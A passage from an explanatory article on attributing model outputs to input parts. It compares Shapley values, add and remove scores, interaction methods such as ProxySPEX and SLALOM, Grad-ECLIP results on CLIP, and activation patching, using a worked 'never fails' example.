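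Their evidence for models that match images with text is stronger. They put four images in a grid and measured what share of an explanation's weight linked each word to the right image. In one version of CLIP, a widely used image–text model, extending the gradient method Grad-ECLIP in this way raised the score from chance level (0.25) to 0.84. The original method is an easy baseline to beat because it doesn't score word–image pairs separately. Two existing interaction methods scored 0.79 and 0.86.

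### Choosing for a purpose

A search for parts to investigate needs one number per part, so sharing out the interactions is acceptable. But a complete method can give an important part a score of zero. If the log-odds with both words in the "never fails" example were 0 instead of 3, both Shapley values would be zero, even though either word alone lowers the log-odds by 2. It is safer to score each part twice, once for adding it to the starting point and once for removing it from the end point. Parts with a large positive or negative score on either measure are worth investigating. A large gap between the two scores is a sign of interaction or of the part's own curvature.

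A score can predict the effect of a removal only if it describes that particular removal. Removing "never" from the full sentence lowers the log-odds by 5, but its Shapley value is only 1.5. The removal scores are right for each word separately, but adding them predicts a fall of 10 when both words are removed, and the true fall is 3. Predicting many different removals requires a function with interactions, such as the one ProxySPEX fits, and it should be fitted to masks that remove about as much text as those removals do. SLALOM, which gives each token two numbers, is a compromise that takes less computation and is suitable when competition for attention causes most of the interaction.

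An explanation of a mechanism should report single effects and interactions separately. But even when reported separately, −2, −2 and +7 only describe how the output depends on the words. An attention head that attends to "never" and reverses the meaning of "fails" could produce these numbers, and so could a neuron that responds to the whole phrase. To distinguish these mechanisms, we have to patch inside the model, for example by changing only the head's input from the position of "never" and checking whether the +7 disappears.
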